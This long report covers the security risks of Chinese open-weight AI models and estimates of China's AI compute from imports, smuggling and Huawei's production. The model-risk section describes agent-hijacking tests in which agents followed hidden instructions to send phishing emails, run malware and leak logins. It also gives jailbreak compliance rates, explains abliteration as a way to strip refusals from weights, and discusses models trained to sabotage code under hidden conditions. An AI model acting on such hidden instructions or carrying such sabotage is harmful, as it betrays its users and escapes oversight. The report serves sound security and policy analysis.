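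American law also lets intelligence agencies demand data from companies. But an American company can fight an order in court, and some have done so publicly, as Apple did in 2016 when the FBI wanted its help to unlock an iPhone. A Chinese company would have no comparable way to challenge an intelligence request, and the duty of secrecy means outsiders might never hear that it had objected. The lack of public proof that the companies cooperate is therefore weak evidence that they don't.

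However, Chinese agencies can use these powers to demand only the data a company has. That includes questions US users type into DeepSeek's app, because DeepSeek receives them. But DeepSeek never sees the questions when a US company runs its weights on the US company's own servers.

### Risks to the people who use the models

Many American companies run Chinese models themselves. Airbnb told House investigators that it uses customized Qwen models on computers in the US for customer support. Airbnb and DoorDash said they had never paid a Chinese developer. Companies that run a model themselves avoid the most obvious data risk, but the model may still have been built with weaknesses or political bias.

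CAISI's September 2025 tests of DeepSeek's models included one for *agent hijacking*, in which an AI agent follows malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. A badly trained agent that reads email, for example, may obey a hidden instruction to send the user's password to a stranger. CAISI found that agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow such instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

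Another test used *jailbreaking*, which means wording a request to get around a model's refusals. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models.

Two months later, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking for political bias with a larger set of questions. The model agreed with about 26% of party talking points when asked in Chinese, about the same as R1-0528, but with only 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. The risk of censorship is therefore greatest for people who use the models in Chinese, including those who live abroad. CAISI published no hijacking or jailbreaking results for this model.

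The security of Chinese models can improve. In July 2026 CAISI put Z.AI's GLM-5.2 in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents, and hid malicious instructions in them. None of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked it. CAISI then used software that kept generating new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. DeepSeek most likely did poorly in 2025 because it put less work into security, since anyone deliberately sabotaging a model would probably avoid flaws that standard tests detect.

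Deliberate sabotage would be much harder to find. A developer could train a model to write flawed code only in certain circumstances, and nobody can yet rule this out by inspecting the weights. The House committees warn that ordinary tests may miss such behavior. They compare the spread of Chinese models to that of Huawei's telecom equipment, which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. They also note that companies can adapt and rename a model, so a customer may not know where it came from.

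AI software from any country is hard to audit, and War on the Rocks' *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (2026) describes this as a problem with the technology itself. But it matters more as Chinese models spread, and the article puts their share of global AI use at 30% by the end of 2025, up from 1% a year earlier. For most businesses, the sensible response is to find out which model they are running, limit what it can access and test it, whether the model is Chinese or American.

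### Why nobody can take back open weights

A company that offers a closed model can watch for misuse, ban accounts, add filters, and switch the model off if it discovers a serious problem. It loses all of these options if it publishes the weights, because thousands of people may have copies within days, and deleting the original file does not affect those copies.

Users can also remove a model's own refusals. One method, *abliteration*, compares the model's internal activity when it refuses requests with its activity when it answers them, to find a pattern associated with refusing. The user then edits the weights so that the model can no longer produce that pattern. The House committees say that stripping the safeguards from Z.AI's GLM-5.3 takes only a few thousand dollars' worth of compute.

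Attackers often don't need to get around a model's safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious hacking requests, and public jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. But it never refused when CAISI gave it 10 tasks that involved building working attacks on software and did not say the purpose was malicious. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail, though CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks either.

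The most detailed safeguard tests of GLM-5.3 come from Anthropic, a competitor of its developer, Z.AI. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Z.AI may have been careless, but its decision to publish the weights matters more than the weak safeguards, because stronger refusals would mainly have stopped people who lack the skill or money to remove them.

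GLM-5.3 is good at hacking. The security company Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That is the best result Irregular has recorded for an open model. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. The House committees conclude that Chinese models are no longer a safe six months behind in hacking, but Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 about that far behind.

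Criminals may already be using open models. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House committees cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The tool's use does not establish who the attacker was or whether the attacks would have failed without AI.

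Hackers also use closed American models. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic's safeguards failed to prevent this, but the company noticed, banned the accounts and warned the victims, which nobody can do when the model runs on the attacker's own computer.

An American open-weight model would carry the same risk. In late 2025, OpenAI's gpt-oss was about as good at hacking as Kimi K2 Thinking, which had less than a twentieth as many downloads in its first month. The concern is now mainly about Chinese developers because they publish the most capable open models. Chip restrictions can delay the next such model but don't affect those that people have already downloaded.

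Open models help defenders too, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge. The organizations with early access to Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. A small bank or hospital without that access can now search its own systems with GLM-5.3. But repairing a flaw on every affected machine takes longer than finding it, so attackers probably benefit more in the first months after a release.

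## Foreign chips inside China: legal imports and smuggling

At the end of 2025, the AI chips inside China probably had the combined computing power of about 2 million Nvidia H100s, roughly a tenth of the world's total. Smugglers may have brought in a third of that. These figures are rough because Chinese companies don't publish how many chips they own and smugglers avoid leaving records. Analysts have tried to estimate the totals by adding up the supply of chips, working backward from how much AI people in China use, and reading customs records.

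### Counting by supply, by demand and at the border

Aqib Zakaria adds up the supply in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* and arrives at 2.8 million H100e:

| Source of compute | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
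| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

The total is about 14% of the 20 million H100e that the leading chip designers have sold worldwide. More than a third of that total is compute that Chinese companies rent in other countries, and without it the total is 1.8 million H100e.

Zakaria is most confident about legal imports, because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. The range for the total comes from adding the four low ends together and the four high ends together. The total would reach either extreme only if all four estimates missed in the same direction, so its range is probably wider than it needs to be, provided the four separate ranges are right.

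Nick Corvino made a separate estimate for ChinaTalk from the demand side. Corvino guesses that chatbots, business software, video generators, recommendation systems, surveillance and the like keep 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. Chips that serve users are busy about 55% of the time, so this work needs more chips than that. Training needs another 128,000, a figure Corvino scales up from the chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model. Finally, Corvino assumes that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are working at any moment, since many are in transit, in reserve or waiting for installation:

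237,000 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 431,000

431,000 + 128,000 = 559,000

559,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

The match is weaker evidence than it looks, even though the two authors did not compare numbers until they had finished. If 10% of the chips are working instead of 20%, Corvino's answer doubles to 5.6 million, and at 30% it falls to 1.9 million. The method also seems to count idle time twice, because the 559,000 already includes idle chips and is then divided by 20%, which is meant to be the share of chips that are working. Only about 271,000 are working on average (the 237,000 plus about 34,000 for training, spread over the year). Dividing that number by 0.20 gives 1.4 million, half of Corvino's answer.

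According to a reader of Zakaria's article, a speech on a Chinese government website put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). That equals about 1.6 million H100s if the figure refers to 16-bit operations, close to Zakaria's 1.8 million for chips inside China, but only 0.8 million if it refers to 8-bit operations.

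The third method uses customs records. Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, so most of them cross a border before installation. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* combines these records with estimates of China's own production and finds that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

Customs records have gaps too. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, 366% more than a year earlier, but that figure alone doesn't show whether the machines stayed in Malaysian data centers or went on to China. Customs offices also record dollar values for broad categories of goods, so analysts have to estimate how many AI chips a shipment contained.

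Counting known data centers works less well for China than for the US. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat such a count as a lower bound because it covers only the Chinese systems that researchers could verify.

### Why Epoch AI also gives a figure of 5%

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. This is half the customs figure, mainly because the estimate covers only chips from Nvidia, AMD (Nvidia's smaller American rival) and Huawei, and excludes smuggled chips. It also attributes rented chips to the cloud company that owns them.

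Zakaria's numbers roughly account for the difference. Legal imports of 460,000 H100e and Huawei's 700,000 total 1.16 million, or 5.8% of the 20 million sold worldwide. Other Chinese chipmakers add about 200,000, and Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e brings the total to about 2 million, or 10%. The customs figure covers a different period, so the close match is partly luck.

Whichever figure is right, American companies have far more computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Google alone owns about 5 million H100e, more than twice the total inside China.

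### What China has bought legally

These are Zakaria's estimates of legal imports, which rely heavily on Epoch AI's data:

| Chip | When China could buy it | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| AMD MI250X | Until October 2022 | 3,000 | 600 |
| Nvidia A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
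| Nvidia H20 | 2024 to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI308X | From 2024 | 32,500 | 21,500 |

The A100 figures are the least certain because Nvidia sold that chip worldwide. It designed the A800, H800 and H20 for China, so nearly all of those went there.

The H20 makes up about half of China's legal imports measured in H100e, and the other chips total only about 240,000 H100e. But this unit understates how useful the H20 is for serving users. Measured by memory speed, 1.5 million H20s are equivalent to nearly 1.8 million H100s. China's legal imports are therefore much better suited to running models than to training them.

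### How many H200s arrived

The H200 could have changed this, because it is as fast as the H100 and has more memory. On November 19, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. The approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026 and cover the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X. If all the approved chips had arrived, they would have provided almost twice the compute China had legally imported over the previous six years.

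Most of the H200s that Washington cleared for China had not arrived by August. In mid-July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of the chips, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to a Financial Times report cited in Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Washington had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000, but Beijing wanted them to keep the rest outside the mainland to protect Chinese chipmakers. Beijing decides on imports case by case, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

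Nvidia's accounts give the best upper limit on how many of these chips China bought legally. The company sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed H200-generation products to China in its third quarter and then stopped, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). That was about 2% of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data center revenue that quarter. Nvidia did not say how many chips it sold. At $25,000 each, the price of an H100 in two of the smuggling cases that Epoch AI has collected, $2.4 billion would buy 96,000 chips. The H200 probably costs more, so the real number is probably lower. China therefore bought at most about a tenth as many chips as Washington had approved.

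The disclosure caused an outcry in Washington because 272,000 of the approved chips were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, which are all on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) quotes Chris McGuire as saying that over 30% of the AI chips "sent to China" went to listed companies. But that figure is their share of the chips approved, and nobody has published a breakdown of deliveries.

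Early in 2026, the researcher Erich Grunewald forecast that China would acquire chips equal to about 320,000 of Nvidia's B300s that year, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. Grunewald expected about 60% of this to be legally imported H200s, 25% to be Huawei chips made in China, and the rest to be smuggled chips or Huawei chips made abroad illegally. A B300 equals about 2.5 H100e, so Grunewald expected about 480,000 H200s, around five times the number implied by Nvidia's sales. The US government approved more than enough chips to meet the forecast, but the Chinese government was less willing to let them in. If the rest of the forecast is right, China's total for the year will be near the bottom of the forecast range.

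### Estimating smuggling from known cases

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved 660,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This figure combines two estimates, one of chips diverted from their declared route and one of chips resold inside China. Nearly every smuggled chip should pass through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

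Epoch AI collected allegations from indictments and news reports about chips diverted to China in 2024 and 2025. The allegations add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for nearly 90% of the H100e total: Supermicro, an American server maker, with 141,000, and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, with 111,000.

Some of the allegations may be false or exaggerated, and some of the chips may not have reached China, so Epoch AI discounts the total. Then it scales the result up to allow for smuggling that nobody has discovered. A simplified version shows how much depends on that second step. Suppose that three quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all of the others reached China, and reduce the sum by a fifth for inaccurate reporting:

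(0.75 × 141,000 + 0.5 × 111,000 + 30,000) × 0.8 ≈ 153,000

To get the total, divide by the share of smuggling that has come to light:

| Share detected | Total smuggled (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 612,000 |
| 80% | 191,000 |

Epoch AI's full simulation of diversion gives an estimate of 530,000, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Varying the assumed detection rate alone can produce almost the whole range, and there is little direct evidence about that rate. Epoch AI's central value of 25% draws on research into tax evasion (25% detected) and corporate fraud (33%). It argues that chip smuggling is more likely to be detected than drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender exposes earlier shipments.

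The calculation also applies one detection rate to every case. Investigators are probably more likely to notice a scheme worth billions of dollars than a dealer with a few hundred chips. If they detect 80% of the largest schemes and 10% of the rest, the same evidence implies a total of only about 400,000.

### Estimating smuggling from the black market

The resale estimate multiplies the number of dealers by how much each one sells. In 2024, The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors of banned chips, and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell them. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 dealers for that year, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. It also assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips go through dealers whom reporters could find. With middling values, the sum for 2024 is:

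75 dealers × 1,560 chips ÷ 0.82 ≈ 143,000 chips

The range of sales per dealer is so wide that the result could easily be several times too high or too low. Dealers may also claim to have chips they don't, or sell chips to one another, so that some are counted twice. But the market is clearly large. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of banned chips reached China in about three months of 2025, while the US government was blocking sales of the H20.

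The resale method gives an estimate of 700,000 H100e for the two years combined, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI then averages random draws from the two simulations, giving more weight to the diversion simulation. It acknowledges that averaging narrows the range and raises the central estimate, so the combined result looks slightly more precise than the evidence justifies.

Other researchers have reached similar figures. Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated smuggling in 2024 for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and Zakaria extended their work to 2025 for ChinaTalk. These are the central estimates in H100e, with 90% ranges:

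| Period | CNAS and ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| 2025 | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Through 2025 | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The total of 452,000 is a little higher than the estimates behind it support, because Zakaria counted all of the roughly 140,000 chips CNAS estimated for 2024 as H100s, though about a third were probably slower A100s. Epoch AI's estimates are higher mainly because it assumes smugglers moved more of the newest chips.

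The agreement between the estimates does not strongly confirm them, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed much of the CNAS method. The estimates also share evidence. Zakaria's estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when news of the Supermicro case broke.

Trade data provides a more independent check. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, because selling these chips is legal in China, so an importer there can declare them openly, while an exporter who declared their destination would risk trouble. The gap could also have innocent explanations, such as servers made in Malaysia passing through Singapore, which China may record as Malaysian imports while Malaysia records exports to Singapore. If the whole $3.2 billion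 gap were smuggling, it would amount to roughly 180,000 H100e at the prices and mix of chips that Epoch AI assumes for Supermicro. The other estimates may include some of the same chips, so adding this figure to them could count those chips twice.

Researchers can trace only a tiny part of this trade from public documents. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. Most of these buyers have ties to the government and the defense industry. The findings show that restricted chips reach sensitive buyers, but they are little help in estimating the size of the whole trade.

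If Epoch AI's central estimate is right, smuggling has brought China more compute than legal imports have, and nearly three times as much as legal imports other than the H20. So smuggled chips matter most for training. But they may be less useful than their speed suggests, because Nvidia doesn't service them and it is unclear how well Chinese engineers can keep a large cluster of them running.

### Supermicro and Megaspeed

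Two cases account for so much of the diversion estimate that the strength of the evidence for them matters. In the Supermicro case, the Justice Department has charged several employees and arrested a company executive. Prosecutors accuse the employees of selling $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that sent them on to China. An indictment is stronger evidence than a news report because prosecutors must show a grand jury probable cause, but it is still an accusation.

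The indictment alleges that most of the servers went to China, but it traces only $510 million worth, which arrived in April and May of 2025. If those servers held the same mix of chips as the full set, they would amount to about 29,000 H100e, a fifth of the 141,000 that Epoch AI lists for the case. Epoch AI accounts for some of this uncertainty by assuming that between half and all of the servers reached China.

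The evidence against Megaspeed is weaker. Bloomberg reported that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's data centers and found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips. The missing 50,000 could be in China, or in warehouses, in transit or at sites that Nvidia did not visit. C4ADS found that Megaspeed's ownership is hard to trace and that its ultimate owners may have ties to China. Those findings are grounds for suspicion, but they don't show where the chips are. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

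Epoch AI's database includes a case with a plea deal, involving a company called Hao Global. According to the deal, 1,776 H100s are believed to have reached China, which is less than 1% of the compute in the database. The real total is surely much larger than prosecutors have proved, because courts work slowly and smugglers hide their activity. But figures in the hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips are estimates.

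### Huang's testimony

Megaspeed is also at the center of the scandal in which Jensen Huang briefly lost his job in November 2026. He had not disclosed a relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive with alleged ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang disputes that she is a Chinese asset, according to PBS News. Nvidia's board reinstated him before the end of the month. House investigators then questioned him behind closed doors for more than 11 hours, and on December 3 he faced a public hearing of the Senate Banking Committee.

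At the Senate hearing, Huang admitted for the first time that smugglers are getting Nvidia chips into China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). The admission is credible because it goes against Nvidia's interests, but he gave no number that would help choose between 200,000 and 1.5 million H100e.

The senators were more interested in what Nvidia knew. Huang's defense is that it didn't know (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). A Republican senator has demanded letters from the Commerce Department that would show whether the government had warned Nvidia about Megaspeed. The House Foreign Affairs Committee says some of Nvidia's applications to sell chips legally also relied on "possible chip-smuggling fronts", though its announcement does not name them. The Senate committee has authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary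 Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17 (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

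## Chips made in China

Huawei, the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, will produce about 1.5 million of them in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI. That is probably more than smugglers brought into China in 2025. But Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips equal to 23 million H100e, so Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the upper end of what Epoch AI's estimates plausibly allow. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each Huawei chip does about a seventh as much arithmetic.

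### What limits Huawei's output

Huawei designs its Ascend AI chips, and other companies make most of the parts. Each chip needs logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic), memory, and a package that joins them.

SMIC makes the logic dies. It can't buy EUV lithography machines, so it uses older machines that use longer-wavelength light and prints the finest patterns in several exposures. Each extra exposure takes time and can introduce errors. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimeter, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this two-to-one advantage through 2030.

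Many of SMIC's dies don't work. In Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, the reported yield (the share of dies that work) is below 50% for SMIC's 7-nanometer process and 90% for TSMC's. Large dies are the hardest to make, because one defect can ruin a whole die. If defects fall at random, with D defects per square centimeter on average, the yield of a die with area A is

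yield = e^(−A × D)

Epoch AI gives the example of a Huawei phone processor with an area of 137 mm² and an assumed yield of 70%, which implies about 0.26 defects per square centimeter. At the same defect rate, Ascend dies would do much worse:

| Die | Area (mm²) | Yield | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone processor | 137 | 70% | 320 |
| Ascend 950 | 400 | 35% | 50 |
| Ascend 910C | 665 | 18% | 14 |

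This is probably why Huawei made the dies of its new chip, the Ascend 950, so much smaller than those of the 910C, its best chip of 2025. The smaller dies make the 950 slower. Both chips use two logic dies, but the 950 counts as only about 0.5 H100e and the 910C as 0.76.

Huawei could use larger dies for the 910C because many of them came from TSMC. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC in violation of the export controls. The orders went through Sophgo, a Chinese company. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and reported the matter to the authorities, and it says it followed the rules.

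SMIC's yields make Ascend chips expensive, but they probably do not limit how many are made today. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026. At 50 working dies per wafer, they would take about 43,000 wafers, or 3,600 a month. Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month by 2026, so the 950s would need only about 6% of its capacity. The rest has to be shared among phone processors and other chips.

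### The shortage of memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is much scarcer. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the market. In December 2024 the US announced limits on HBM sales to China, with full compliance due at the end of the month. Between the announcement and that deadline, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China, by Patel and colleagues' count. In total, Chinese companies built up a reserve of about 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each. Huawei used much of its share in 2025, and Epoch AI expects it to use up the rest in 2026.

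China's main memory maker, CXMT, has only begun to replace this supply. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT was starting 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and will be starting 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Turning a new wafer into part of a finished AI chip takes about five months, so much of the growth in 2026 will not add to Huawei's output until 2027. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese factories.

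Huawei has partly worked around the shortage by making two versions of the 950 chip. The 950PR, built to process users' prompts, probably uses a slower kind of memory that CXMT can make in quantity. Processing prompts takes a lot of arithmetic but needs less memory speed, because the chip can work on all the words at once. The 950DT, built for training models and generating answers, has memory two and a half times as fast.

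The remaining shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) has created a black market. Reuters' *Exclusive-China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) cites people in the industry who say that Chinese chipmakers rely increasingly on gray-market memory, which costs them several times what foreign buyers pay. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026), citing a report in The Information, describes one route that uses decoy processors. US rules ban exports of HBM on its own, but whether a packaged chip can be exported depends on its processor. Smugglers therefore have foreign firms attach Samsung and SK Hynix memory to processors too weak for any data center. Couriers carry the packages from Hong Kong into mainland China, where workshops melt the solder and remove the memory. Many of the memory stacks crack or warp in the process.

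A Shenzhen broker told The Information that the price of one unit of HBM3E, a recent type of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. The report relies on anonymous sources and gives no volumes, so it shows how the memory is smuggled and what it costs, but little about how much is smuggled. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled HBM is also very rough. It is based on unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors allegedly involved in the trade.

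### Packaging

The last step, packaging, places the logic and memory side by side on a base called an interposer, with thousands of fine wires between them. A mistake can waste both good dies and scarce memory. China is strong in packaging, since firms such as JCET and Tongfu have done it for the world's chipmakers for decades. But Huawei now needs a lot from them, because it plans to quadruple the performance of its chips between the Ascend 950 and the 970, due in late 2028. The 970's manufacturing process will probably add only about 20% to transistor density, so nearly all the rest of the gain has to come from larger dies or more of them in each package.

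### Why estimates for 2026 differ

Epoch AI builds its forecast for 2026 from the memory available for each chip. The H100e column multiplies the number of chips by 0.76 for the 910C and by 0.5 for the 950:

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM from the reserve and smuggling in 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
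| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million chips, according to The Wall Street Journal. This agrees with the estimated total but isn't evidence for the mix of chips, which Epoch AI calls uncertain.

The Institute for Progress estimate that Feith gave the Senate is lower, at 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents (155,000 to 400,000 H100e). Even the top of that range is less than half of Epoch AI's figure. Memory is probably the main reason for the difference. Without the 950PR and the 910Cs made with leftover or smuggled HBM, Epoch AI's forecast falls to about 160,000 H100e, close to the bottom of the Institute's range.

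Patel and colleagues made a similarly low forecast in September 2025, expecting Chinese HBM to be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs in 2026. They dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models, but Huawei then built half of its 2026 chips around it. The number of chips Huawei makes will nearly double from 2025, but their total computing power will grow by only about 60%, because the 950 is slower than the 910C.

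The two estimates also use different American totals. The Institute's equals about 17 million H100e, while Epoch AI expects 23 million from Nvidia alone. If the Institute had used Epoch AI's total, Huawei's share would have been even lower.

Other Chinese companies add to the supply. Cambricon shipped about 142,000 AI chips in 2025, according to *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026). One of Reuters' sources said Iluvatar CoreX is sending 100,000 to ByteDance this year. These chips are most useful for serving users and running smaller experiments, since chips from different makers are hard to combine in one training run.

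### What the chips do in practice

Counting in H100e understates how well Huawei's chips serve users, as it does for the H20, and overstates how well they train models. By that measure, a B300 equals about five Ascend 950s. In Cunningham's model of actual performance, the GB300, a version of the B300, is worth eight to ten Ascends for training a frontier model but only about three 950DTs for serving one.

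Training on Chinese chips goes worse than their specifications suggest, partly because of software. Nvidia's CUDA is more than 15 years old, and developers have found and fixed many of its problems. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is newer, and Blablová and Rahman report that developers complain of bugs, crashes and poor documentation. In a well-tuned Huawei training run on about 6,000 Ascends, the chips did useful work at only 30% of their peak speed. CANN should improve as more Chinese developers use it, especially because the shortage of Nvidia chips gives them a reason to work on it.

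The 950DT does better at serving models, which depends on memory speed, because its memory is half as fast as the B300's. Epoch AI assumed that a 950DT would cost $20,000 and a B300 $40,000, so both would deliver the same memory speed per dollar. Reuters reported in September 2026, however, that Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000, for a 950DT card. At that price, the 950DT delivers about half as much memory speed per dollar as a $40,000 B300. It may still be a good buy for a Chinese company that can't legally import a B300 and would have to pay smugglers' prices for one.

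Huawei also makes up for weak chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 910Cs with fast optical connections, while Nvidia's standard system joins 72 chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* puts the system at 300 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second, about 1.7 times as many as Nvidia's system at the time. It also uses about four times as much power, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, though electricity is cheap and plentiful in parts of China.

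Huawei's next system is supposed to connect 8,192 chips. At that size, Huawei can't give every pair of chips a full-speed connection, so distant chips will have to share links that may get congested. Huawei hasn't published measurements that would show how much this matters.

### The Horinger data center

One of the largest known groups of Ascend chips is at Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates its computing power at 81,000 H100e. That is about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger.

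Cottier and Bye started with satellite images. Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the number and size of the cooling units on a building's roof show roughly how much power the equipment inside can use. Four buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Three of them seemed to be running. In one image, for example, the fans had colored "ghosts", which appear when something moves while the satellite takes the picture.

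Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) concludes that the three buildings hold about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, based partly on which chips Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened. It also takes account of a report that about 76% of the racks in the area are in use, and expects the fourth building to raise the total to the equivalent of 104,000 H100s by late December.

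The estimate ranges from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e because cooling equipment doesn't reveal which chips a data center contains or how many are switched on. Even the top of the range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's computing power.

### What Chinese developers have trained and served on these chips

Chinese developers have mostly used American chips for training. Blablová and Rahman looked at 130 notable Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that over 90% were trained on Western hardware. When DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

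DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026 and said it had optimized the model for Huawei's Ascend chips. Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used Ascend chips for part of the training, but neither DeepSeek nor Huawei has said which stage. Pre-training, in which a model learns from trillions of words, takes huge amounts of arithmetic and constant communication among thousands of chips. In the later stages, developers use much of the compute to generate and score the model's answers. This work is closer to serving users and suits Ascend better.

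In July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, answered investors' questions in private, and a transcript spread online. According to the transcript, Liang said DeepSeek had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek then paused a planned funding round and that Liang was frustrated by the leak. This makes the transcript more likely to be real, though some of its numbers could still be wrong.

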